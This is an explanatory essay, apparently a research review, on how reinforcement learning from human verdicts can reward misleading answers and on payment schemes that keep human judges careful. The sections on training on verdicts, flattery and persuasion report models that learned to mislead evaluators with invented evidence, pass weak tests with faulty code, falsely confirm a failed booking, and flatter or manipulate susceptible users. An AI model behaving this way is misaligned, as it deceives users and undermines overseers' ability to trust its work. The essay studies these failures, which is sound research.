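With only 10 answers to choose from, the judge who makes rare large errors does nearly as well as a perfect judge. With 1,000, that judge does worse than with 10, because there is almost always an overrated answer and it always wins. In this simple example, every overrated answer gets the same 10 extra points, so quality recovers once there are many overrated answers and the judge picks the best of them. If the errors instead follow a power law, larger errors keep appearing as the number of answers grows, and the winner's expected quality falls towards the average.

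A fabricated statistic that most judges believe is an error of this kind. Training also repeats the selection many times and makes whatever wins more common, so a trick that appeared in one answer out of 200 at the start can become a normal feature of the model's answers. Independent errors in a single pile of 100 do not capture this growth.

### What training on verdicts did to human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. In one task, a small Llama 2 model answered two-option questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired on the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which option was correct. They could consult the passage but had far too little time to read all of it. They earned $3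 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

In the other task, a small DeepSeek model wrote programs, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to say whether each was correct. They could write their own tests and run the code. The researchers already knew the right answers to both tasks, so they could check the judges' verdicts before and after training.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, given without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of different models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This crude rule had a correlation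 of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

The table gives the change in how often judges approved the model's answers, the share of verdicts that were wrong, and the share of wrong answers that judges approved.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
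|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Reduced effort doesn't explain the errors, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, making more errors on the trained model's answers.

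In a control run, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead. The model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. So the problem came from what the reward measured, not from training the model harder.

The untrained reading model also invented evidence, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was hard to follow, so judges relied on their tests, and the faulty programs could pass all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's failed the judge's tests.

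The design partly explains the programming result, because rewarding a model for passing two simple tests encourages it to write programs that pass simple tests. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to attribute to the design, because the researchers used a widely accepted source of human comparisons and did nothing to encourage deception. However, both models were small, and the researchers note that they did not vary the judges' skill or try feedback more detailed than right or wrong.

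Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could identify faulty programs. An earlier probe had done so for a model deliberately trained to sabotage its code, scoring 99.3% on a measure where 50% is chance. A similar probe did little better than chance on the model trained with the two-test reward. A better probe might succeed, but the result fits the worry that training can produce misleading answers without any recognisable intention for a judge to find.

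### Flattery and hidden failures

Unlike Wen and colleagues' judges, who were trying to find the correct answer, users who click a thumbs-up button may be reacting to how an answer made them feel. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model, which had already been through safety training, on this kind of rating. Other language models played the users, and the training method used single positive or negative ratings instead of comparisons.

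One of the four settings reproduces the missing-context problem almost exactly. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In the other settings, it learned to endorse users' political opinions, however extreme, encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices that users were considering.

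The researchers then made most users in the therapy setting harder to please with flattery. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while treating everyone else properly. A developer reading a random sample of conversations would mostly see good advice.

Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, although in some cases the answerer learned subtler manipulation. The trained models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

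These results all come from simulated users. Williams and colleagues call the setup for harmful choices unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the model could read background text that described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent. A model talking to real people wouldn't be given such a description, though it may learn similar things about them from long conversations. The booking result depends less on this, because people don't have to be gullible to believe a confirmation they can't check.

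### How far persuasion depends on accuracy

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion by much stronger models on real people. They told the models to persuade by providing information, rather than training them on the listeners' reactions. People rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

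Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI stopped being more persuasive than the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly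 with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

This suggests that when a judge picks the more convincing answer, an extra claim helps an answer win about as much when it is false as when it is true. Finding true claims takes more work than inventing claims, so the reward gives the answerer little reason to look for them. The answers in Tsai and colleagues' Mistral experiment grew more than fivefold in length during training, although length alone doesn't show how many claims a text contains or how many are false. On this evidence, capping the length of answers would be a simple precaution that limits how many claims fit into an answer, though it wouldn't make those claims more accurate.

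In a separate study, people had a conversation and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for politics but much less so for training, because a judge records the verdict within minutes and the developer uses it unchanged.

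The comparison is limited because policy questions involve values as well as facts, and because Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion, not judgments of which of two answers was correct. A paid judge may also read more suspiciously than these participants did, although the judges in Wen and colleagues' study had money at stake and were still misled.

### When the judge is a model

Developers have strong reasons to replace human judges. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports that grading thousands of image captions with a model cost $11.67 and took about a day of a researcher's time. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each on the same work and cost $6,480 in total.

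In the experiment, 208 online workers each described 20 images and earned a $1 bonus for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. Half were told that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and half that a person would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, and spent less time on each one. They pasted in text for 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group, which suggests that more of them were getting outside help.

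ChatGPT gave lower marks to workers who expected an AI judge than to those who expected a human one, 6.05 out of 9 against 6.32. Human graders gave them slightly higher marks, 5.07 against 4.97, partly because the graders liked long captions. When captions were the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders rated the work of people who expected a human judge higher, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. But workers chose the length of their captions after learning who would judge them, so adjusting for length removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

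The workers also seem to have guessed wrong about their judges. The researchers suspect that those who expected a human judge kept their captions short because they thought a person would prefer that. But an extra 100 characters raised the human graders' marks by about one point and ChatGPT's by only half a point. Human answerers adjust to what they imagine the judge will reward. Training on thousands of verdicts gives a model much better information about what the judge does reward.

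A model judge can also be unable to check answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that model judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Such a judge gives the answerer a reason to deceive, whereas random guessing would just remove its reason to be honest.

### Rewarding a claim that only an expert could check

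Judges could protect themselves by refusing to reward anything they can't verify. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can reject it because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

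Every judging round presents the same choice, with less money at stake. Suppose the judge gives a reward of r to claims it can't check and 0.5 to a cautious answer it can check. An expert could find the correct uncheckable answer, but the effort would cancel out 0.1 of the reward. A bluffer could invent an answer with no effort. Because the judge can't tell the two apart, the expert nets r − 0.1 and the bluffer nets r. Bluffing therefore earns the most if r is above 0.5, and the cautious answer earns the most if r is below 0.5. No value of r makes the correct answer that only an expert could give the most rewarding option.

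A language model in training doesn't save effort the way a person does. But correct and invented answers earn the same reward, so training on the verdicts doesn't favor correct ones, and invented answers are usually easier to produce. The problem is milder for the bridge question, where anyone with a free day can open the report, than for the accelerator, where critics would first need to learn physics that perhaps only the AI knows.

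A judge might compromise by scoring each uncheckable claim according to how often such claims turn out to be right. If 80% are right at first, each gets 0.8, and training makes uncheckable claims more common. But right and wrong claims get the same score, so training doesn't favor accuracy, and the share that is right can fall as invented claims multiply. Once that share drops below 50%, the cautious answer scores higher, and training starts to remove uncheckable claims, including correct ones.

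A reward rule favours experts only if bluffers do worse under it than people who tell the truth. For example, the rule could penalise answers that fail a thorough check, or reward a rival answerer for finding the flaw.

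## Paying judges to be careful

Penalising a bluffer or rewarding a rival for finding a flaw works only if the judge looks at the evidence. The company paying for the verdicts can't directly observe whether the judge does. It also can't trace a fault in the finished model to one careless judge, because training mixes the verdicts of many judges with data from other sources. The company therefore has to estimate each judge's care from a sample of verdicts and pay according to the estimate.

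### A judge who sometimes flips a coin

Liu and colleagues, who treat a careless verdict as a coin flip, use η (eta) for the share of comparisons that a judge attends to. If an attentive judge would pick answer B with probability p, then

P(judge picks B) = η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2.

The judge chooses a level of attention, η, after learning how the company will pay. More attention takes more effort, and in the model each equal increase in η takes at least as much extra effort as the one before. The best η for the company may be below 1, because the last small increases in attention can cost the company more than they are worth.

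The model gives each judge a single η for all comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a judge's state changes during the work and systematically distorts the verdicts. A judge who attends to every comparison in the morning and 60% of them in the afternoon has an average η of 0.8, but a company that checked only morning verdicts would estimate 1. Spreading the checks over the day would correct that estimate, but it would not remove the bias if a tired judge starts picking the shorter answer instead of guessing at random.

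### Three ways to estimate attention

The traditional check is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons and count how often the two agree. Let p_e be the probability that the expert picks B. Liu and colleagues define the alignment between judge and expert as

c = 4 × (p − 1/2) × (p_e − 1/2),

and show that the expected rate of agreement is (1 + cη)/2, with c averaged over the comparisons. If an attentive judge picks B 75% of the time and the expert picks it 80% of the time, c is 0.3. A fully attentive judge then agrees with the expert on 65% of comparisons, and a judge with an η of 0.8 agrees on 62%. The difference is small because the judge and the expert would often disagree even if both were careful.

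A gold question is a comparison whose right verdict the company already knows. The company mixes it in with the other comparisons without telling the judge. If an attentive judge always gets it right, the expected score is (1 + η)/2, which is 90% when η = 0.8 and 100% when η = 1. This is the expert formula with c = 1.

The company can also show the judge the same pair twice and count how often the verdicts match, which Liu and colleagues call self-consistency monitoring. In the model, even an attentive judge gives a different verdict the second time with probability δ/2. The expected rate of matches is then (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2. When δ is 0.1, this rate rises from 86% at an η of 0.8 to 95% at an η of 1. The check needs no expert or right answer, and it doesn't penalise a judge for unusual tastes.

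The last column of the table gives roughly how many checks a company would need to tell the two judges apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

| Check | Score if η = 0.8 | Score if η = 1 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert, c = 0.3 | 62% | 65% | 2,800 |
| Gold questions, attentive judge always right | 90% | 100% | 30 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.1 | 86% | 95% | 110 |

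Liu and colleagues also calculated a lower limit on how many verdicts an expert would have to audit, using four collections of comparisons. They made the auditor's task as easy as possible by allowing any statistical test, even one that uses the true probability that people prefer each answer. They took these probabilities from the data or from preference models, which they regard as better than human experts at the task. On three of the four collections, an auditor would still have to inspect 100 to 500 verdicts per judge to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because one answer in each pair was usually clearly better. A company that reviewed its judges weekly, at 1,000 verdicts each, would have to audit a large share of the verdicts it bought.

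### How consistent judges are in practice

The case for repeated pairs depends on δ, which the company can't observe. The 68% match rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is far below the 95% in the example, and in the formula it means that (1 − δ) × η is 0.36. A company that assumed a δ of 0.1 would conclude that these people had attended to only 40% of the comparisons. But full attention and a δ of 0.64 would produce the same match rate. Repeated pairs measure only the product, so the company can't use them to tell a careless judge from a careful one whose preferences aren't settled.

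The study's data suggest that unsettled preferences were part of the problem. People were less consistent on choices they had originally marked as only "slightly better", and the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test models. By contrast, Liu and colleagues assume a δ of 0.02 in their main simulations of pay, which means that attentive judges repeat 99% of their verdicts. They report that the general pattern also holds for other values.

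People are more consistent on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. The researchers also included pairs of identical answers, and 46 of the 48 ratings for these pairs were the maximum score. It is probably easier to see that two texts are alike than to decide which is better.

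Reversing the order matters because a judge who always picks the first answer would otherwise give the same verdict every time. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) applied the test to model judges comparing research ideas. Claude Opus 4.8 gave consistent verdicts on significance and clarity in only 72.3% to 76.0% of cases when the order was reversed, and fatigue can't explain the inconsistent ones.

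### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions do well in the table because their answers are certain. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for them in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The right verdict must be clear, because a wrong verdict on a close call is weak evidence of carelessness. The questions must also look like the rest of the work, because a judge who can recognise them will be careful only with them.

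The researchers find candidate gold questions by running a reward model over unjudged comparisons and keeping those where its predicted probability is furthest from 50%. In most of six existing collections, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons whose predictions were furthest from 50%. The researchers suggest that human experts then filter the candidates. They also recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, since judges can share a small set with one another.

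To test the method, they recruited 90 people on Prolific, a site for online studies, to pick the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were checks. Half the participants got gold questions chosen by the reward model as their checks. The other half got the same questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common device in surveys. All participants were told in the instructions that they would get a bonus worth half the base pay for passing both checks.

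Participants who passed the disguised gold questions chose the expected answer in 92.2% of the other comparisons, and those who failed at least one did so in 81.1%. With the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions therefore separated careful judges from careless ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because it had no group without a bonus. Each person also answered only seven ordinary questions, all with fairly clear answers.

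A reward model used to choose gold questions may repeat the mistakes of the earlier judges whose choices it was trained on. If 99% of them had picked the confident falsehood about the bridge, the model might score it highly enough to make it the answer to a gold question. A judge who had read page 140 would then fail the check for answering correctly. The expert filter would catch this only if the experts opened the report.

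*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check whether users are attentive without knowing the right verdict for any single comparison. A developer shows users answers from two models, one known to be stronger overall, and measures how often each user prefers the stronger model. If that model gives the better answer on 80% of prompts, an attentive user who can recognise the better answer picks the model 80% of the time, while a user who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. But a user who always prefers the longer answer would also look attentive if the stronger model wrote longer answers.

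### Threshold bonuses and linear pay

Two simple contracts tie pay to these measurements. A threshold contract adds a fixed bonus to the base fee if the judge passes enough checks, such as 90 matches out of 100 repeated pairs. A linear contract pays the same amount for each match.

Liu and colleagues compare both contracts with the ideal case, in which the company can see η. The company's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a threshold contract and 1/n under a linear one, where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 reduces the shortfall by a factor of about 14 with a threshold contract and 100 with a linear one. The researchers prove that no contract improves on the 1/n rate. These rates leave out constants, so they don't determine which contract is better for a particular number of checks.

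The shortfall exists because most people dislike risk. Luck affects a judge's measured score and therefore their pay, so the company has to pay more to make the job acceptable. Suppose it wants a judge to earn $30 a week more at full attention than at an η of 0.8. Full attention raises agreement with an expert by only 3 percentage points, so the company has to pay $10 a point. With 100 audits, luck typically moves that score by about 5 points, which changes pay by about $48. Full attention raises the score on repeated pairs by 9 points, so $3.33 a point is enough, and luck typically changes pay by about $7. If judges cared only about their average pay, a linear contract would reach the ideal with a single check.

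A threshold does not solve the problem of luck, because a judge who faces more checks can relax slightly and still be likely to pass. If judges could choose only among a few fixed levels of attention, the shortfall would shrink exponentially as checks were added, but they can adjust their attention gradually. With a δ of 0.1 and a pass mark of 90%, a fully attentive judge reaches the mark on 100 checks about 99% of the time. With 1,000 checks, a judge has nearly the same chance with an η of only 0.93, and with 10,000 checks an η of 0.90 is enough. If the company raises the pass mark, the judge will again settle just above it, where bad luck can still cost the bonus.

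However, thresholds have a practical advantage over linear pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a company can use a threshold to hold judges close to a chosen standard, which gives it more definite control over how much effort they make.

### When a model has already suggested the verdict

These contracts assume that the judge works alone. Labelling platforms now often show judges a model's suggestion to review, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that this can make any payment based on accuracy ineffective. If the suggestions are right 99% of the time, a judge who accepts them all is also right 99% of the time, so checking adds almost nothing to their pay.

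In a simple version of Yin and colleagues' model, a judge who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the wrong suggestions. Suppose this effort costs the judge e²/2 dollars per comparison. If the company pays R dollars for each correct verdict, the judge does best with an effort of R times the suggestions' error rate. To get an effort of 0.8, the company must pay $8 per correct verdict when 10% of suggestions are wrong, and $80 when 1% are wrong, although the effort costs the judge only 32 cents. Yin and colleagues prove that, as long as pay can't fall below zero, any payment based on accuracy has to grow without limit as the suggestions improve. This includes payment for accuracy on gold questions that come with the model's usual suggestions, which are nearly always correct.

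They propose planting wrong suggestions. If the company does this in 5% of comparisons and pays $16 for each planted error the judge corrects, the judge again chooses an effort of 0.8. The bonus costs an average of 64 cents per comparison, however accurate the model is. The planted errors must resemble the model's real mistakes, so the researchers suggest reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. They tested the scheme only with simulated judges who choose their effort as the theory predicts. The scheme also requires the company to know the right answer wherever it plants an error.

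### Paying for stated probabilities

So far, a judge who is 51% sure and a judge who is 99% sure give the same verdict. A company could ask judges to state probabilities instead, but the payment must not reward exaggeration. If a judge earned $3 times the probability they gave to the correct answer, a judge who was 70% sure of B would earn an average of $1.74 by reporting 70% and $2.10 by reporting 100%.

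A proper scoring rule gives judges the highest expected pay when they state their true beliefs. The logarithmic rule pays a fixed sum plus a multiple of the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer. The table shows what a judge who is 70% sure of B would earn if the rule paid $3 plus $1 times that logarithm.

| Probability stated for B | Pay if B is correct | Pay if A is correct | Expected pay |
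|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.31 | $2.31 | $2.31 |
| 70% | $2.64 | $1.80 | $2.39 |
| 90% | $2.89 | $0.70 | $2.24 |
| 99% | $2.99 | −$1.61 | $1.61 |

A judge with belief p who states q expects to be paid the fixed sum plus p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p. Because the logarithm bends downwards, that point is the maximum, so the judge expects the highest payment from stating her true belief, whatever it is.

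The rule also rewards judges for finding out more. If reading the bridge report would make the judge 95% sure of one answer or the other, expected pay would rise from $2.39 to $2.80, but an extra 41 cents doesn't justify a day of reading. To make the day worth $200, the company would have to multiply the stakes by almost 500, and a judge who was then confidently wrong would lose more than $1,000. Judges who dislike risk would state probabilities closer to 50% to protect themselves.

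Judges' ignorance could do less harm if they report honest probabilities. A judge who knows that the report is missing can state 50%, which pushes training towards neither answer. But a judge who sincerely trusts confident answers will state 70% for the false one, and the payment rule is designed to reward that honesty. The judge might eventually learn from repeated losses to trust such answers less.

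For any of this to work, the company must eventually learn which answer was correct, though not every time. It can pick a few comparisons at random after the judge has answered, investigate only those, and make the judge's pay depend more heavily on each one to compensate. That would work for the bridge report, but the donor choosing a health programme might wait ten years for a result, and a question of taste has no correct answer. If the company uses an expert's verdict in place of the truth, the judge does best by reporting the probability that the expert will pick B. When the truth can't be observed, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, which bases pay on the reports of other judges.

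### Consistency without care

A judge who always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict on every repeated pair, in either order, without reading either answer. That judge scores 100%, while an attentive judge with a δ of 0.1 scores 95%, so a contract based on repeated pairs pays the inattentive judge more. The judges who picked the false answer about the bridge because it sounded complete would also repeat their verdict reliably. A judge can also stay consistent by keeping notes of earlier choices.

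A judge who misreads the question can still answer consistently, so repeating the same pairs of answers won't reveal the misunderstanding. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the company means something else. They recommend interviewing judges about how they interpret the criteria, or comparing how different groups use them.

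Selecting consistent judges can also change the opinions in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's view of whether the prompt was harmful. If inconsistency were only random error, the less consistent group's scores would be noisier but not necessarily lower. The researchers leave open whether removing these people would produce a better reward model.

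Gold questions would catch a judge who always picks the longer answer, if the shorter answer is sometimes right. But they can cover only comparisons the company can check, and choosing questions whose answers are certain favours easy ones. A judge can pass them all and still offer no useful judgment on a hard comparison. In another collection, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so even attentive people can lack a settled opinion.

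Judges can be paid for agreeing with an expert on any comparison, but this gives them a reason to guess what the expert will say. In the earlier example, an attentive judge who reports an honest view agrees with the expert 65% of the time. A judge who knows the expert's tastes and always picks the expert's likely choice agrees 80% of the time. That gain of 15 percentage points is as large as the gain from moving from coin flipping to full attention. If the judge honestly leans the other way and picks B only 25% of the time, c becomes −0.3 and agreement falls to 35%, so the judge would earn more by flipping a coin.

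This does no harm if the expert has read page 140 and the judge can best predict the expert by reading it too. On matters of taste, though, the company pays many judges and gets one person's preferences. And if the expert also finds confident answers convincing, judges learn to pick them.

### Who assesses the expert

Liu and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts to audit hundreds of verdicts per judge could hire those experts as the judges. It would then need a way to assess them. Gold questions would require someone to certify the answers, and repeated pairs would measure only an expert's consistency.

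Adding levels of more senior experts raises the cost, and the company still has to trust the verdicts of the people at the top. If each level audits 30% of the verdicts from the level below, working at the same speed, 100 judges need 30 experts, who need 9 senior experts, who need about 3 more people above them. That adds about 40 salaries.

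## Paying by agreement when there is no answer key

A company with no expert to check its judges can still compare them with one another. The simplest way is to show two judges the same pair of answers and pay each $1 if their verdicts match, a rule economists call output agreement. Nobody has to know which answer is correct, so the company can use the rule for matters of taste or for questions that nobody can settle for ten years.

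If two judges each earn $1 when their verdicts match, careful judges can earn less than careless ones. Two careful judges who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 49% of comparisons and both wrong on 9%. Their verdicts match 58% of the time, so each earns an average of 58 cents per comparison. Two judges who always pick the longer answer match every time and earn $1 each without reading anything.

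Reading carefully and picking the longer answer are both equilibria. If length is unrelated to quality, a careful judge whose partner picks the longer answer earns 50 cents, so neither judge gains by giving up the shortcut alone. A judge with a careful partner earns 58 cents by reading and 50 cents by taking the shortcut, so the judge will keep reading if they would do the work for less than 8 cents. The shortcut pays more when both judges use it, and it takes no work.

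### When an honest judge expects to disagree

Output agreement can also lead a careful judge to lie. In the bridge example, 73 of 100 judges picked the false answer A. A judge who has read page 140, and who guesses that most others haven't, expects to earn 27 cents by choosing B and 73 cents by choosing A.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, work out when this problem does not arise. In their rule, judges rank several answers, and the company pays each judge according to how many pairs they put in the same order as another judge. Before reading, the judges must have no reason to expect any answer to be better than another. Each judge must also be more likely to see two answers in their true order than in the reverse order. A judge who leans towards one answer can then expect others to lean the same way, and so can expect to earn more by ranking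 honestly.

The guarantee covers judges who dislike risk. Most rules of this kind guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average pay. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that this is enough only for people who value every extra dollar equally. Under the ranking rule, an honest judge is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given level of pay.

The bridge question violates the second condition because judges without the report are more likely to get the order wrong. The researchers' strongest result, that no other joint strategy pays better than honesty, also assumes that judges cannot coordinate on some outside ordering of the answers, but they could do so by ordering the answers by length.

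### Paying for what a verdict predicts

Honest judges face another problem if they mark single answers as sound or flawed and most answers are sound. Suppose 80% are sound and judges are right 70% of the time. A judge who finds a fault should still think the answer is probably sound, and should expect a second judge to say "sound" 55% of the time. Under output agreement, the judge therefore does best to say "sound" despite having found a fault.

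*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) calls its solution peer prediction. The company treats each judge's report as a forecast of the next judge's report and pays for that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, "flawed" counts as a 55% forecast that the second judge will say "sound", and "sound" counts as a 66% forecast. If the rule pays $1 plus $1 times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the second judge's actual report, a judge who has found a fault expects 31 cents for reporting it and 29 cents for hiding it. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the company can scale up the payments to make effort worthwhile.

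To turn reports into forecasts, the company has to know how common faults are and how often judges miss them. There is also a dishonest equilibrium in which every judge always says "sound". Each judge then earns 59 cents in the example, compared with an average of 34 cents when everyone is honest.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for that background knowledge by asking people for both their own answer and a forecast of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, and people earn a separate score for the accuracy of their forecasts.

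On the bridge question, suppose 27% of judges choose B but the judges forecast 20%. B then scores ln(27/20), or 0.30, and A scores ln(73/80), or −0.09, so the minority with the right answer would earn more than the majority. Prelec proved that honesty gives the highest expected score, even for people who think they are in the minority. He did not prove that the correct answer will always be more common than forecast.

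The guarantee holds only if a very large number of people answer each question, while NVIDIA's public collection had three to five judges for each pair. A later version works with small groups, but it pays the most when everyone gives the same answer. These methods were also built for people who already have an opinion, such as customers who have used a product, whereas a judge of model answers has to do some work to form one.

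### Subtracting agreement by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, address that case by using each judge's verdicts on several items. They pay for agreement, then subtract the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. To estimate it, the company looks at comparisons that only one of the two judges made. If the judges chose the left-hand answer in shares f and g of those comparisons, then

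pay = (1 if the verdicts match, otherwise 0) − [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)].

Two judges who always choose the left-hand answer match every time, but the company expects them to match every time, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Judges who flip coins also earn 0 on average. Careful judges who are right 70% of the time earn 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 if the company randomises the order of the answers. In the example with sound and flawed answers, careful judges say "sound" 62% of the time and would agree by chance on 53% of items, so they earn about 0.05, while judges who say "sound" every time now earn 0.

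Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any judge more. This holds even if judges differ in ability or change their strategy from one item to the next. The company needs only a few verdicts on each item and doesn't have to know how accurate its judges are, but it must scale the payments to cover their effort. If careful reading costs a judge 5 cents per comparison, an average payment of 0.08 units covers that only if a unit is worth more than 62.5 cents.

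The proof treats a verdict given without effort as a coin flip. But every judge can see without effort which answer is longer. When the company randomises the order, the longer answer is on the left half the time, so judges who always choose it would be expected to agree by chance on 50% of comparisons. But they agree on all of them, so they earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, more than six times what careful judges earn. Judges who read the answers would earn 0.32 if they were right 90% of the time, and would have to be right every time to earn 0.50.

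Judges can coordinate without communicating if they all judge answers by length. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that judges cannot collude because they don't know who their partners are, but anonymity doesn't prevent this kind of coordination.

### Why a better formula doesn't solve the problem

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study signals that judges can observe with little effort. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays and can see the length, formatting and number of grammatical errors at a glance. The paper covers every rule that pays judges using only the judges' reports and doesn't require the company to know in advance how those reports are distributed.

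Their argument is that any such rule bases pay only on the judges' reports. There could be a set of items on which verdicts based on length follow exactly the same statistical pattern as careful verdicts, and the rule would then pay the same for both. Since careful verdicts take effort, every judge would be better off using length. For any such rule, there are therefore situations in which careful honesty leaves every judge worse off than some other equilibrium.

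This doesn't prove that judges will find the lazy equilibrium. By then, some experiments had found that people reported honestly, while another had found that they colluded on uninformative reports.

If the company can obtain a few trustworthy verdicts, it might combine them with peer prediction. Gao and colleagues compare this with a simpler scheme, which pays judges for agreeing with a trusted evaluator on the comparisons the evaluator checks and pays a flat fee for the rest. They show that, under natural conditions, the simpler scheme never needs more checks than the combined one for any of the peer-prediction rules they examine.

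Paying for agreement on unchecked comparisons can greatly increase the share that the company has to check. Suppose careful reading costs a judge 2 cents, the trusted evaluator is always right, and a checked comparison pays $1 for agreeing with the evaluator, minus the usual deduction for chance. A careful judge then earns an average of 20 cents per checked comparison, while a judge who picks the longer answer earns nothing. If the company pays a flat fee for the rest, it has to check 10% of comparisons to cover the 2-cent cost of careful reading. If it uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for the rest, judges who pick the longer answer earn 50 cents on each unchecked comparison. The company would then have to check about 71% before a group of careful judges earned more than a group that picked the longer answer.

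Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as wasteful. Their model assumes that judges have no signal they can all read with little effort, so their rule needs no checks. Gao and colleagues assume that such a signal exists, which fits written answers better because judges can always see an answer's length. However, their comparison counts only the number of checks and ignores the cost of the payments, so it suits grades or points better than wages.

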